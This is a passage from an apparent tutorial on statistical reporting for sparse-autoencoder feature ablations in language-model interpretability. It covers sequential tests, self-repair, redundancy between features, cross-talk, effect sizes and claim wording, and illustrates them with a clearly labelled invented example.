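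Sequential methods allow this kind of monitoring. Some treat the evidence as money in a betting game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a researcher starts with 1 unit and, before each invented prompt, bets 31% of the current capital that ablation will lower the logit difference. A drop multiplies the capital by 1.31 and a rise multiplies it by 0.69. If drops and rises are equally likely, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The researcher can check after every prompt and stop as soon as the capital reaches 20.

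For the invented feature, about 66% of prompts show a drop, so the capital typically reaches 20 after about 60 prompts. Such a running total is an e-process, which means that its value is a valid e-value whenever the researcher stops. (This version tests whether drops and rises are equally common, not whether the mean is zero.)

In a 2026 workshop poster, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera builds an e-process for each candidate feature from paired ablations and applies e-BH across the features. On an artificial task with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs, with a permitted false discovery rate of 5%. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it selected 6 of 89 candidate features, five of which have published interpretations that fit the task. When six of 89 candidates are selected, each needs an e-value of at least 89/(6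 × 0.05), or about 297.

The other 83 features may still have effects, because a method that makes no false discoveries when 5% are allowed may also miss real ones. Khera also tried knockoffs, a method that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) had proposed for SAEs, and it selected none of the features. It compares each feature with a synthetic copy that has similar correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the outcome. This tests whether a feature's activation carries extra information about the outcome, which is a different question from what happens when the feature is removed, as Khera tests.

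The e-BH guarantee holds even when features depend on each other, but it doesn't cover dependence between prompts. In the betting game, someone who had seen ten drops from one template could predict the eleventh, so the game would no longer be fair. The hypothetical researcher could bet on template averages instead, but would then need about 21 templates to reach an e-value of 20, about as many as the experiment has.

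*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) takes a similar approach to estimation, using confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new observation, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true average. The researcher can stop at any point and report the current interval, or stop once the lower limit exceeds a chosen threshold, such as the smallest effect of interest.

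Asiaee's simplest version uses only the number of observations and the range of the score. For a score between 0 and 1 and 2,000 observations, the interval extends 0.070 on each side, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval with a fixed sample size. A second version uses betting and adapts to how much the scores vary. On circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, its interval extended about 0.005 on each side instead of 0.070. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the betting version needed 102 prompts to establish an average restoration of at least 90%, while the simplest version needed 1,875.

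These guarantees require independent inputs from a population that the researcher has specified. A researcher who scans many components also needs to correct for multiple comparisons, and Asiaee suggests Bonferroni as the simplest option. The score must also have known limits, which a logit difference lacks. Asiaee suggests either clipping extreme values or using other confidence sequences that require extra assumptions about the distribution.

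Clipping can bias the average when effects are small. Asiaee's restoration score raises any prompt's percentage below 0% to 0% and lowers any above 100% to 100%. This does little harm for a circuit that restores about 97%, but a single feature with no average effect would get an average above zero, as it would on any metric that can't be negative.

Clipping the raw drop symmetrically avoids this. If the invented researcher limited each drop to between −0.25 and 0.25 logits, five SDs either side of zero, hardly any values would change. But the simple confidence sequence would then need about 6,800 independent prompts to exclude zero. In Asiaee's experiments, the betting version reduced the number of observations by a factor of 10 to 30. A similar reduction here would bring the 6,800 down to a few hundred, still several times the 49 that a test with a fixed sample size needs for 80% power.

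## Does a small ablation effect mean that the feature matters little?

Ablation measures how the output changes when one feature is missing and the rest of the model can compensate. A feature that contributes a lot to the intact model's output can therefore have a small ablation effect, as can a feature that contributes nothing. With enough templates, a researcher could measure the hypothetical drop of 0.020 logits as precisely as they liked, but they couldn't tell from the drop alone which kind of feature they had ablated.

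### When either of two features is enough

In a simplified version of the invented example, two features, P and Q, are both active on plural nouns, and later layers favour "are" as long as at least one is present.

| Ablated (invented example) | Logit difference | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.50 | – |
| P | 3.50 | 0 |
| Q | 3.50 | 0 |
| P and Q | 0.50 | 3.00 |

A researcher who tested one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing more prompts would not correct this mistake, because the true effect of ablating either feature alone is zero. Only ablating both together shows that the model gets all its information about the noun's number from these two features.

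The interaction between P and Q is the joint drop minus the two single drops, here 3.00 − 0 − 0 = 3.00. It is positive when either feature can compensate for the loss of the other. If the model needed both features, ablating P, Q or both would lower the logit difference by 3.00. The interaction would then be −3.00, because adding up the single drops would count the same 3.00 twice.

### Split concepts and saturated outputs

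An SAE can also divide one concept among several features. If removing a concept lowers the logit difference by 0.20 and the SAE splits the concept evenly among ten features, ablating any one of them may lower it by only 0.020. The size of the drop then depends partly on how finely the SAE divides the concept.

Splitting also makes it hard to find the same feature in another SAE, because a one-to-one match can't pair a feature with the several it has split into. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* therefore also tests replacements built from several features. One method sums at most eight features, at each step choosing the one that brings the total closest to the original feature's contribution. Another fits a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE.

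A saturated output also hides effects, because a probability already close to 100% hardly moves. Logit differences avoid this problem, but a computation inside the model can saturate too. Later layers might respond fully to moderate evidence for a plural, and more evidence would then have no further effect.

Sharma's aircraft classifier could involve any of these. Suppressing single features never changed its prediction, and Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread across several features and parts of the image. That is plausible, but single ablations would give the same result if the classifier hardly used the suppressed features.

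### The Hydra effect and later work on self-repair

In self-repair, a later component changes its behaviour after an ablation, whereas Q in the two-feature example does the same thing whether or not P is present. Researchers first noticed self-repair in 2022 in GPT-2 small's circuit for the IOI task, where "backup" heads took over when the main heads were missing. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

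McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They compared two measures on 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the leading token's logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers can change in response. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt whatever depends on the layer.

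In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) normally lower the leading token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with a simple model. A component produces x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f.

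| | f with x intact | Output | f with x ablated | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u | u |

Ablating x changes nothing in either row. In the first row, x's contribution never reaches the output, while in the second, x produces the whole answer in the intact model. We can't distinguish these cases from the ablation result alone.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) later attributed 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task to two heads that normally lower the logit of the correct name. When the main heads no longer promote the name, these two suppress it less. Zhang and Nanda tried to detect the same two harmful heads with different metrics.

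In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the measurements to single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the difference of 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

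Some self-repair comes from normalization rather than from backup components. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its length, a step called LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Ablation often shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. For the invented feature, if ablation shortened the final residual stream by only 0.5%, a logit difference of 3.50 would rise by about 0.018, nearly as much as the entire observed drop.

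Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect, but whose ablation is perfectly repaired, is irrelevant or is important and compensated for. They are not very worried about this when finding circuits, because a few components matter so much that they stand out even after partial repair. That reasoning doesn't apply to a feature with an effect of 0.020. These studies also examined heads and layers, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect of their own.

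### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every pair of features for redundancy is rarely practical. With 24,576 features there are about 302 million pairs. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start instead from a set of components that the researcher already suspects, and look for whatever becomes important once that set is gone:

1. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the output changes.
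2. Ablate the suspected set and record the output.
3. Ablate the set together with each candidate, and measure how much the output changes compared with step 2.
4. Rank the candidates by how much larger their effect is in step 3 than in step 1.

This requires measuring each candidate's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the suspected set removed. In the two-feature example, removing P raises Q's effect from 0 to 3.00, while an irrelevant feature's effect stays at 0. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a feature like Q from an irrelevant one. They also show that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve three or more components.

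One test used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had documented three main heads and eight backups. Ablating the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that other damage didn't produce the same result, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the main heads in depth and in the damage they caused. Removing the 16 closest sets instead of the main heads lowered the figure to 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

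They then removed the main heads and held other heads at their original outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond. Holding the eight documented backups fixed caused a further loss of 0.57 logits. Holding the eight heads that the method ranked highest fixed caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the result for random heads varied a lot. This is good evidence that the heads the method recovered do the repairing. On other mechanisms, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

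With the other nine plural features ablated, restoring the invented feature raised the logit difference by 0.020, exactly as much as removing it from the intact model had lowered it. Its effect did not grow, so none of those nine is a backup for it. If there is a backup, it lies outside the group, perhaps in a later layer. A backup there could be inactive until the feature is ablated, so the researcher would have to recompute the later layers' SAE activations after the ablation and include features that were inactive before it.

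### Why patching and ablation can disagree

A component can have a large effect when patched and a small effect when ablated, or the reverse, even without self-repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network in which each component adds a separate contribution to the output. Patching a component from prompt A into prompt B changes B's output by the component's contribution on A minus its contribution on B, whereas ablating it on B removes only its contribution on B. The size of one effect therefore doesn't limit the size of the other.

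This invented example is based on his proof. "The keys to the cabinet" has a logit difference of 3.50, and "The key to the cabinet" has one of −1.00, so the model favours "is" on the singular prompt. Three directions each contribute +1.00 on the plural prompt and −0.50 on the singular one, and a constant adds 0.50 on each prompt. (A contribution along a direction can change sign, although an SAE feature's activation can't be negative.) The second row shows a different case, in which a feature favours "is" equally on both prompts.

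| Singular prompt, starting at −1.00 (invented example) | After patching from the plural prompt | After ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of three directions: +1.00 on plural, −0.50 on singular | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Feature that contributes −1.50 on both | −1.00 | +0.50 |

Patching any one of the three directions is sufficient to change the answer to "are", but ablating any one leaves the answer "is" unchanged, so no single direction is necessary for it. Ablating all three changes the answer. In the second row, the results are reversed. Therefore, finding that a component has a large effect when patched but little effect when ablated does not prove self-repair.

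Real components affect one another, and Khemais found that his idealised predictions became less accurate as these interactions grew stronger. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the rank correlation between interaction strength and prediction accuracy was −0.83 across 39 ablation set-ups. An apparently clean cut-off in the first 14 set-ups did not hold in the other 25.

### Cumulative ablation curves

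If a researcher ranks the features and ablates the top one, then the top two and so on, the shape of the resulting curve shows how the features share the work. Suppose four invented features are candidates for the 3.00 logits that depend on a noun being plural:

| Drop after ablating (invented example) | 1 feature | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first feature does everything | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
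| Each does a quarter | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| None has a role | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical until the final point, so redundancy and irrelevance look the same if the curve stops too early. The final point alone wouldn't separate the first three rows, which all end at 3.00.

An informal experiment from 2026 measured such a curve for induction, where the model should continue a repeated sequence by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. The researcher trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and ranked the features by how much more active they were on 2,000 induction sequences than on matched controls. Before any ablation, the model with the SAE inserted got about 58% of the sequences right.

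| Features ablated | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Average per added feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 5 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| Top 10 | 4.7 | 0.42 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 | 0.28 |
| Top 50 | 10.1 | 0.05 |
| 50 random features | under 1 | – |

The top five features account for about a quarter of the effect of ablating the top fifty, so no small group accounts for most of it. The later features add less on average. If all fifty had matched the average of the first five, the drop would have been 26 points instead of the measured 10.1. Even with all fifty ablated, the model kept more than four fifths of its accuracy. Either other features and layers carry most of the induction signal or something compensates for the loss.

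The fifty random features are a weak control. The SAE allows 100 active features per token, so if the fifty were drawn from the whole dictionary, only about 0.3 of them would have been active at any position on average. Ablating random features matched for activity would probably have had a larger effect. The result also depends on the SAE. With SAEs retrained from two other random starts, ablating the top fifty features gave drops of 18.8 and 12.2 points.

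The researcher also looked for the attention head that drives the top-ranked feature. Zero-ablating one head cut the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a simple connection between the two. But mean-ablating the same head raised the activation by 7%, and mean-ablating any other head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%. Many heads might each contribute a little, or several might each be enough to drive the feature on their own. Ablating one head at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, just as ablating one feature at a time can't distinguish them for features.

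*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar curves for a simple classifier that recognises actions from SAE features. With a standard SAE, ablating the 50 features with the largest weights lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while ablating 50 random features left it at 19.2%. With one variant of the SAE, ablating the top 500 lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%. The classifier only adds up weighted features and stayed fixed, so it could not compensate for the ablated ones. A gradual decline in its accuracy therefore means that many features contribute to its predictions.

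In one of the combinations that Hoang and colleagues tested, ablating nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The group clearly matters, but the joint result alone doesn't show how much each feature contributes. One feature could account for most of the drop, or ablating any one alone could have little effect.

### The opposite reading: cross-talk

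The drop of 0.020 could also exaggerate the feature's role because of cross-talk. An SAE has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and removing one feature slightly changes what later layers read along other features' directions.

Suppose that later layers read the noun's number from one direction, and that removing a feature along it lowers the logit difference by 1.00. Removing an unrelated feature with the same activation, whose direction has a cosine of 0.02 with the first, would lower it by 0.020. As we saw earlier, 0.02 is a typical cosine between random directions in Gemma-2-2B. Because the cosine is the same on every prompt, cross-talk can push the output in a consistent direction, so a consistent effect across prompts is not evidence that the feature has a role.

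On this reading, the invented feature might detect that a word ends in "s", which usually goes with being plural, while the model computes agreement from something else. Ablating the feature causes the drop, but only because of where its direction happens to lie. This fits the matched controls fairly well, since two of the 50 had at least as large an effect.

Joint ablations can also have small effects. After Munigety ablated fifteen name features together, GPT-2 small still answered about 98% of the prompts correctly. A small joint effect like this could mean that the features hardly matter or that the model has backups for them outside the ablated set.

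### Experiments that separate the two readings

| Experiment | If the feature has a hidden role | If the effect is cross-talk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate it with likely partners | more than the sum of the single drops | about the sum |
| Reduce its activation step by step, past zero | little change at first, then a fast one | a steady change, much like the controls' |
| Add it to singular prompts | "are" gains more than with controls | about as much as with controls |
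| Test tokens that don't depend on number | little change | about as much change as for "are" against "is" |

The first experiment needs good candidates for the partners. Conditional co-ablation can suggest some, and features with similar activations or directions are also candidates. Matched random groups of the same size should go through the same test, because the damage from ablating unrelated features together may also differ from the sum of their individual effects.

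The second is a dose-response experiment. If the invented feature acts linearly, halving its activation lowers the logit difference by 0.010, removing it lowers it by 0.020, and reversing its sign lowers it by 0.040. Saturation can produce a different pattern. Suppose features P and Q each supply enough evidence to reach a ceiling of 3.00 logits, and later layers add their evidence. Removing P then changes nothing, but reversing its sign cancels Q's evidence and lowers the logit difference by the full 3.00. If later layers respond only to the stronger of the two features, reversing P has no effect, so a flat curve doesn't rule out a backup feature. SAE features also never have negative activations, and pushing any direction far enough disrupts the model, so the controls need the same doses.

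Gong and colleagues varied the amount of ablation differently, by removing one, two or all three main heads. The backup heads contributed more with each removal, while the contribution of matched random heads stayed flat.

Steering can test the opposite change from ablation by adding the feature to singular prompts. If this makes the model prefer "are" after "The key to the cabinet", later layers can respond to the feature as a sign of a plural, but this doesn't prove that they normally do. Khemais cites earlier work in which patching changed a model's answer through a direction that the unmodified model doesn't use.

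The last experiment can reuse the existing runs. "Will" and "would" have the same form after singular and plural nouns, so ablating a feature that matters only for agreement should barely affect the difference between their logits. If ablation also changes that difference by about 0.020, cross-talk becomes the more likely explanation. Prompts where the feature is inactive wouldn't help, since zero ablation does nothing there.

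### Can small effects matter because they add up?

Suppose the experiments confirm that the feature has a small role. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether small effects are important. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variation in single at-bats in major-league baseball is explained by skill. If players' true batting averages have a mean of 0.270 and an SD of 0.025, the answer is about 0.3%. Over 500 at-bats, however, skill would explain about 61% of the variation in batting averages, because luck averages out.

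In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) make a similar argument about correlations. They consider a correlation of 0.05 very small for explaining single events but potentially consequential "in the not-very-long run", provided the estimate is reliable. In *Small Effects*, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2021) compare psychology with genetics, where a trait typically depends on very many variants that each explain a tiny share of the differences between people.

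Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller gave a different defence in 1992, arguing that a small effect can be impressive if the intervention was minimal or the outcome seemed hard to influence, because it then supports a theory even though it has little practical importance. Removing one of a hundred active features is a minimal intervention. But almost every ablation changes the output a little, so the theory has to predict something more specific than a nonzero effect. If one theory is that the invented feature promotes "are" and another is that it suppresses "are", a drop of 0.020 with an interval of 0.007 to 0.033 counts against the second.

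Critics accept that small effects can accumulate but want evidence that they do. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) ask for data or at least a falsifiable argument. They also point out that in a large enough psychological dataset everything correlates with everything else, perhaps at up to 0.10 in some fields. They suggest comparing an effect with others from the same context, and matched controls provide that comparison for ablations.

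In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues found that 31 of the 48 papers citing Götz and colleagues did so to justify the importance of some effect, and that none of the 48 considered arguments against it. They list processes that can enlarge an effect outside the laboratory and others that can shrink it, such as people getting used to a stimulus or acting to counter it. The debate continues in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026).

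In a language model, a small effect would most obviously accumulate over many tokens. Suppose the model chooses between "are" and "is" 10,000 times, always with the invented logit difference of 3.50. Ablating the feature would raise the expected number of errors from about 293 to 299. A longer text would contain more extra errors, but the error rate would still rise by only 2% of its original value. Abelson's argument doesn't change this, because averaging over many choices only makes a small difference easier to see.

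A small effect on single tokens could grow over a passage if one agreement error led to others. After wrongly writing "is", the model might continue as if the noun were singular, or the plural noun earlier in the sentence might lead it to return to plural forms. The effect on single tokens doesn't predict which will happen, but a researcher can find out by letting the model write whole passages with the feature ablated at every token and counting the agreement errors.

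Adding up effects across features is closer to the comparison with genetics. If 300 features each contributed 0.010 logits and their effects were additive, they would explain all 3.00 logits that depend on the noun's number. In the induction experiment, the total effect of fifty features was less than half of what the first five would predict. In the IOI circuit, joint damage was 1.9 times the sum of the single effects. Summing many small effects can therefore overestimate or underestimate their joint effect, and measuring the error requires ablating the features together.

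## How should a small, consistent effect be written up?

A researcher could now describe the invented feature with a t of 12.6 or 3.2, a d_z of 0.40, or a restoration of 20% or 0.7%. Each number measures something different, and any one of them alone will probably mislead a reader. A good write-up first gives the size of the effect in the metric's own units and puts the other numbers next to it.

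### A complete report of the invented experiment

The intervals below account for the 20 templates.

| Item | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| How the feature was chosen | in advance, from its activations on other text; no other target tested |
| Intervention | feature set to zero, in float32; one SAE, one model |
| Prompts | 1,000, from 20 templates with 50 each; feature active on all |
| Baseline logit difference | mean 3.50, SD 1.20 |
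| Raw change | drop of 0.020 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.033), p ≈ 0.005 |
| Spread across prompts | SD of the drops 0.050, d_z 0.40 |
| Direction | 66% of prompts fell (56% to 76%), 34% rose; 15 of 20 templates fell on average |
| Changed answers | 0 from right to wrong, 0 from wrong to right |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.05 logits, fixed in advance; 90% interval for the drop 0.009 to 0.031 |
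| Matched controls | 50, with a mean drop of 0.008 and an SD of 0.006; 2 reached 0.020 (p ≈ 0.06) |
| Restoration, ten plural features ablated | 0.020 of 0.10 logits (0.016 to 0.184), or 20% (6% to 128%) |
| Restoration, plural noun replaced | 0.020 of 3.00 logits (2.58 to 3.42), or 0.7% (0.2% to 1.1%) |

A few invented details are new here: how the researcher chose the feature, the interval for the 66%, and the counts of templates and changed answers, which match what we expected earlier.

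*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends giving the absolute effect first, then the relative effect if it helps, with the p-value only as support. It presents this as the answer to a reviewer who objects that a paper reports p < 0.001 for an improvement of 0.3%. The same objection would apply to the drop in the invented example, which is 0.6% of the baseline.

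Each "±" also needs a label. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist that requires authors to state what variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The invented drop could correctly be reported as "0.020 ± 0.050", using the standard deviation across prompts, or as "0.020 ± 0.006", using the standard error of the mean. A reader who mistakes one for the other will be off by a factor of about eight.

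If the researcher had searched through an SAE, the first row would also need the number of features tested, the correction for multiple tests, and whether the final estimate came from new templates. Moghadasi and Ghaderi explain that they chose Holm's correction over Benjamini–Hochberg because they planned to read the description of every significant feature by hand. They also released the statistics for all the features, so readers can see how close the runners-up were.

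If the researcher chose the feature because its automatic description scored highly, the details of the scoring belong in that row too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that changing the text corpus or the random draw of examples produced lists of top-ranked features that overlapped little more than by chance, an instability that was not visible in the average scores.

### Rewriting the abstract sentence

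Suppose the researcher's draft abstract contains the sentence "Ablating the feature restores 20% of the behaviour, t = 12.6." This sentence needs six corrections.

1. Name the right intervention. "Putting the feature back restores 20% of the behaviour, t = 12.6." Ablation lowered the metric. The 20% comes from a different run, in which the researcher put the feature back while nine others stayed ablated.
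2. Give the numerator and denominator. "Putting the feature back restores 0.020 of the 0.10 logits lost when ten plural features are ablated, t = 12.6." The reader can now see that the whole loss was small, and that "the behaviour" meant a loss of 0.10 from a baseline of 3.50.
3. Lead with the main experiment. "Ablating the feature lowered the logit difference between 'are' and 'is' from 3.50 to 3.48, t = 12.6." The percentage moves to the body of the paper, because an interval from 6% to 128% is too wide for a headline. The past tense limits the sentence to what happened in this experiment.
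4. Replace t with an interval that accounts for the templates. "… from 3.50 to 3.48 (95% interval for the drop 0.007 to 0.033; 1,000 prompts from 20 templates)." This shows how precise the estimate is and removes a t-statistic that treated the prompts as independent.
5. Add the direction and the changed answers. "It fell on 66% of the prompts, and no answers changed." Without this, a reader might assume that a precise average means a drop on nearly every prompt.
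6. Add the controls. "Two of 50 matched controls had at least as large an effect." This shows that the drop is fairly unusual for a feature of this kind, but not unique.

The full version reads:

"Ablating one plural feature lowered the logit difference between 'are' and 'is' from 3.50 to 3.48 (95% interval for the drop 0.007 to 0.033; 1,000 prompts from 20 templates). The logit difference fell on 66% of the prompts, and no answers changed. Two of the 50 matched controls had at least as large an effect."

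This takes about 50 words instead of 10 and sounds much less dramatic, which suits a drop as small as 0.020. If the abstract has room for only one of these sentences, it should be the first, since the second can't be understood without it.

### Five grades of claim

The evidence from an ablation can support claims of different strength. This table separates five of them.

| Claim | What it requires | Does the invented example reach it? |
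| --- | --- | --- |
| Detectable | the clustered interval excludes zero, and the effect is larger than the numerical noise | yes, 0.007 to 0.033 in float32 |
| Same direction on most prompts | the interval for the share of prompts lies above 50% | yes, 56% to 76% |
| Larger than matched controls | a control-based p-value below 0.05, reported with the size of the excess | no, p ≈ 0.06 |
| Large enough to change behaviour | answers change by an amount fixed in advance, on the kind of prompt the claim covers | no, 0 of 1,000 |
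| Explains a stated share of the behaviour | a reference gap that matters and is at least three standard errors from zero, an interval for the share, and controls that restore clearly less | no |

"Most" in the second row only means more than half. The interval of 56% to 76% assumes that the drops follow a normal distribution, and even within it, the logit difference could rise on up to 44% of prompts. "Usually lowers the logit difference" would therefore be fair, but "consistently lowers" would be fair only if the paper explains that it means the average.

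The example narrowly misses the third grade. The researcher can still write that the drop is "larger than 48 of 50 matched controls", which lets readers judge the result. The controls not matched for activation strength (p ≈ 0.02) also support calling the drop unusually large for an active feature in that layer.

Cho and colleagues reached the third grade for single-token features as a group. They pooled thousands of pairs from all layers of Gemma-2-2B, each pair consisting of a single-token feature and a matched control, and found a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁴. They also report a rank-based effect size of 0.56 to 0.70, where 0 means the two kinds of feature do equal damage and 1 means the single-token feature does more in every pair. This effect size measures how reliably the two groups differ, but the changes in logits are still needed to judge whether the difference is large.

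For the fourth grade, the invented researcher could cite the earlier set of nearly undecided prompts, where accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. That drop supports the claim "changes some answers when the model is nearly undecided", provided the paper says how the researcher selected those prompts. Hoang and colleagues report a clearer case. When they ablated a group of nine features together, accuracy was 18.4%, about 19 SDs below the matched controls' average of 93.6%. The published p-value is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but the two accuracies are enough to show the effect.

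With a gap of 0.10 logits, the example misses the fifth grade because the gap is only 2.5 standard errors from zero, which leaves the 20% share too uncertain. With a gap of 3.00 logits, 15 standard errors from zero, the share is a precise 0.7%, but the example still misses the grade because some of the matched controls might restore about as much. The paper can say that the feature "restored 0.7% of the gap", but not that it "explains" that share.

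An effect can reach a later grade without reaching an earlier one. Removing block L2B4 in Kousar and Zia's image classifier changed behaviour but did no more damage than its shuffled control. A paper should therefore name each grade its evidence reaches, not just the highest.

The claim also has to name the intervention, because "the feature affects the prediction" does not distinguish ablating a feature from adding it. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablation supported 183 of 405 features. Adding the feature where it had been inactive supported 262, including 100 that ablation did not support. The paper reports the second result separately because it was not the planned outcome and had no matched controls.

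### Verbs that go beyond the evidence

"Ablating the feature lowered the logit difference" fits the evidence, but none of the five grades shows that the feature "encodes" or "represents" the plural. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the evidence they need. "Predicts" and "activates on" need only a correlation, while "influences" and "ablating X degrades Y" need an intervention. "Encodes", "computes", "controls" and "the circuit" suggest a stronger claim, such as that the mechanism is necessary or unique. They put ablation in the middle category.

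In a pilot study of 50 papers, 53.5% of 185 claims were judged to be ones that could be read as stronger than the method allowed (95% interval 44% to 63%). The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the cause.

The exact rate is uncertain. A language model did the original classification, and when seven models repeated it, the share of claims classified as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also counted hedged claims such as "may encode" at full strength, and they warn against using the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. They also treat "encodes" inconsistently. Their codebook puts it in the strongest category, but the checklist at the end gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. If specialists can read the word both ways, a paper about a drop of 0.020 should avoid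 it or define it.

### What published guidance covers

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) presents the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values. The fifth is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and that even a tiny effect can produce a small p-value if the sample is large or the measurement precise enough. Paired ablations often have both large samples and precise measurements. The fourth principle is that researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed. For simplicity, the statement omits power, types of error and alternative hypotheses.

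The American Psychological Association's *Journal Article Reporting Standards* (2020) are more specific. They include exact p-values, an effect size and interval for each test where possible, how the researchers chose the sample size, any rule for stopping early, and a clear separation of primary, secondary and exploratory hypotheses. But they don't specify which effect size to use. The standard for abstracts is an effect size with either a confidence interval or a significance level. The draft sentence nearly meets this standard. It gives an effect size of 20%, but reports a t of 12.6 instead of a significance level.

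Miller's table formats for language model evaluations list the number of questions, the number of groups they come from, and each score with its standard error in parentheses. For paired comparisons, he adds the difference, its interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores. In this format, the invented ablation would have a difference of −0.020 (0.0063), an interval of −0.033 to −0.007 and a correlation of 0.9991, which shows that the two runs are nearly identical.

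Recent proposals for interpretability focus on what a claim means. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues has seven items: the quantity measured, the kind of evidence the method provides, the kind the claim needs, whether the two kinds match, the alternatives not ruled out, the robustness checks and the scope. None covers the size of the effect, its interval or matched controls. The draft sentence would pass the matching test because its claim is about an intervention and its evidence comes from one.

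*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) has a ten-item checklist for methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. Several items also apply to ablation, including the scalar output, the baseline that defines a feature's absence, the uncertainty and the method's known failure modes.

| Guidance | Effect size and interval | Grouped prompts | Number of tests | Matched controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
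| Wasserstein and Lazar | as a possible supplement | no | yes | no |
| American Psychological Association | yes | no | yes | no |
| Miller | yes | yes | no | no |
| Joshi and colleagues | no | only as a robustness check | no | no |
| *Local Additive Feature Attribution* | uncertainty only | no | no | sanity checks only |

The statistical guidance consistently recommends reporting more than a p-value, and the interpretability checklists consistently recommend defining exactly what was measured. An ablation study should do both. It should also report the matched controls and the reference gap, which none of the five sources covers properly.

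Other proposals address some of these gaps. Asiaee defines each result as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, with an interval. A researcher could calculate the same quantity for every matched control. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting evaluations of AI systems, ties conclusions to decision criteria set in advance and includes guidance on which interpretations are invalid. For the invented feature, the criterion would be the 0.05 logits, and one invalid interpretation would be that the model gets 20% of its plural information from this feature.

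*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten well-known papers and argues that authors should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. In the invented study, these would include the assumptions that setting the feature to zero does little damage beyond removing the feature, and that later layers don't make up for its absence.

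A paper that reports no effect also needs a positive control to show that the test can detect an effect when there is one. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* ablated the direction that, according to the gradient, should most affect the relevant token's logit. The test detected 79% of 94 such ablations in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, so a negative result for a feature is informative but not conclusive.

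### The cost, and a minimum for short papers

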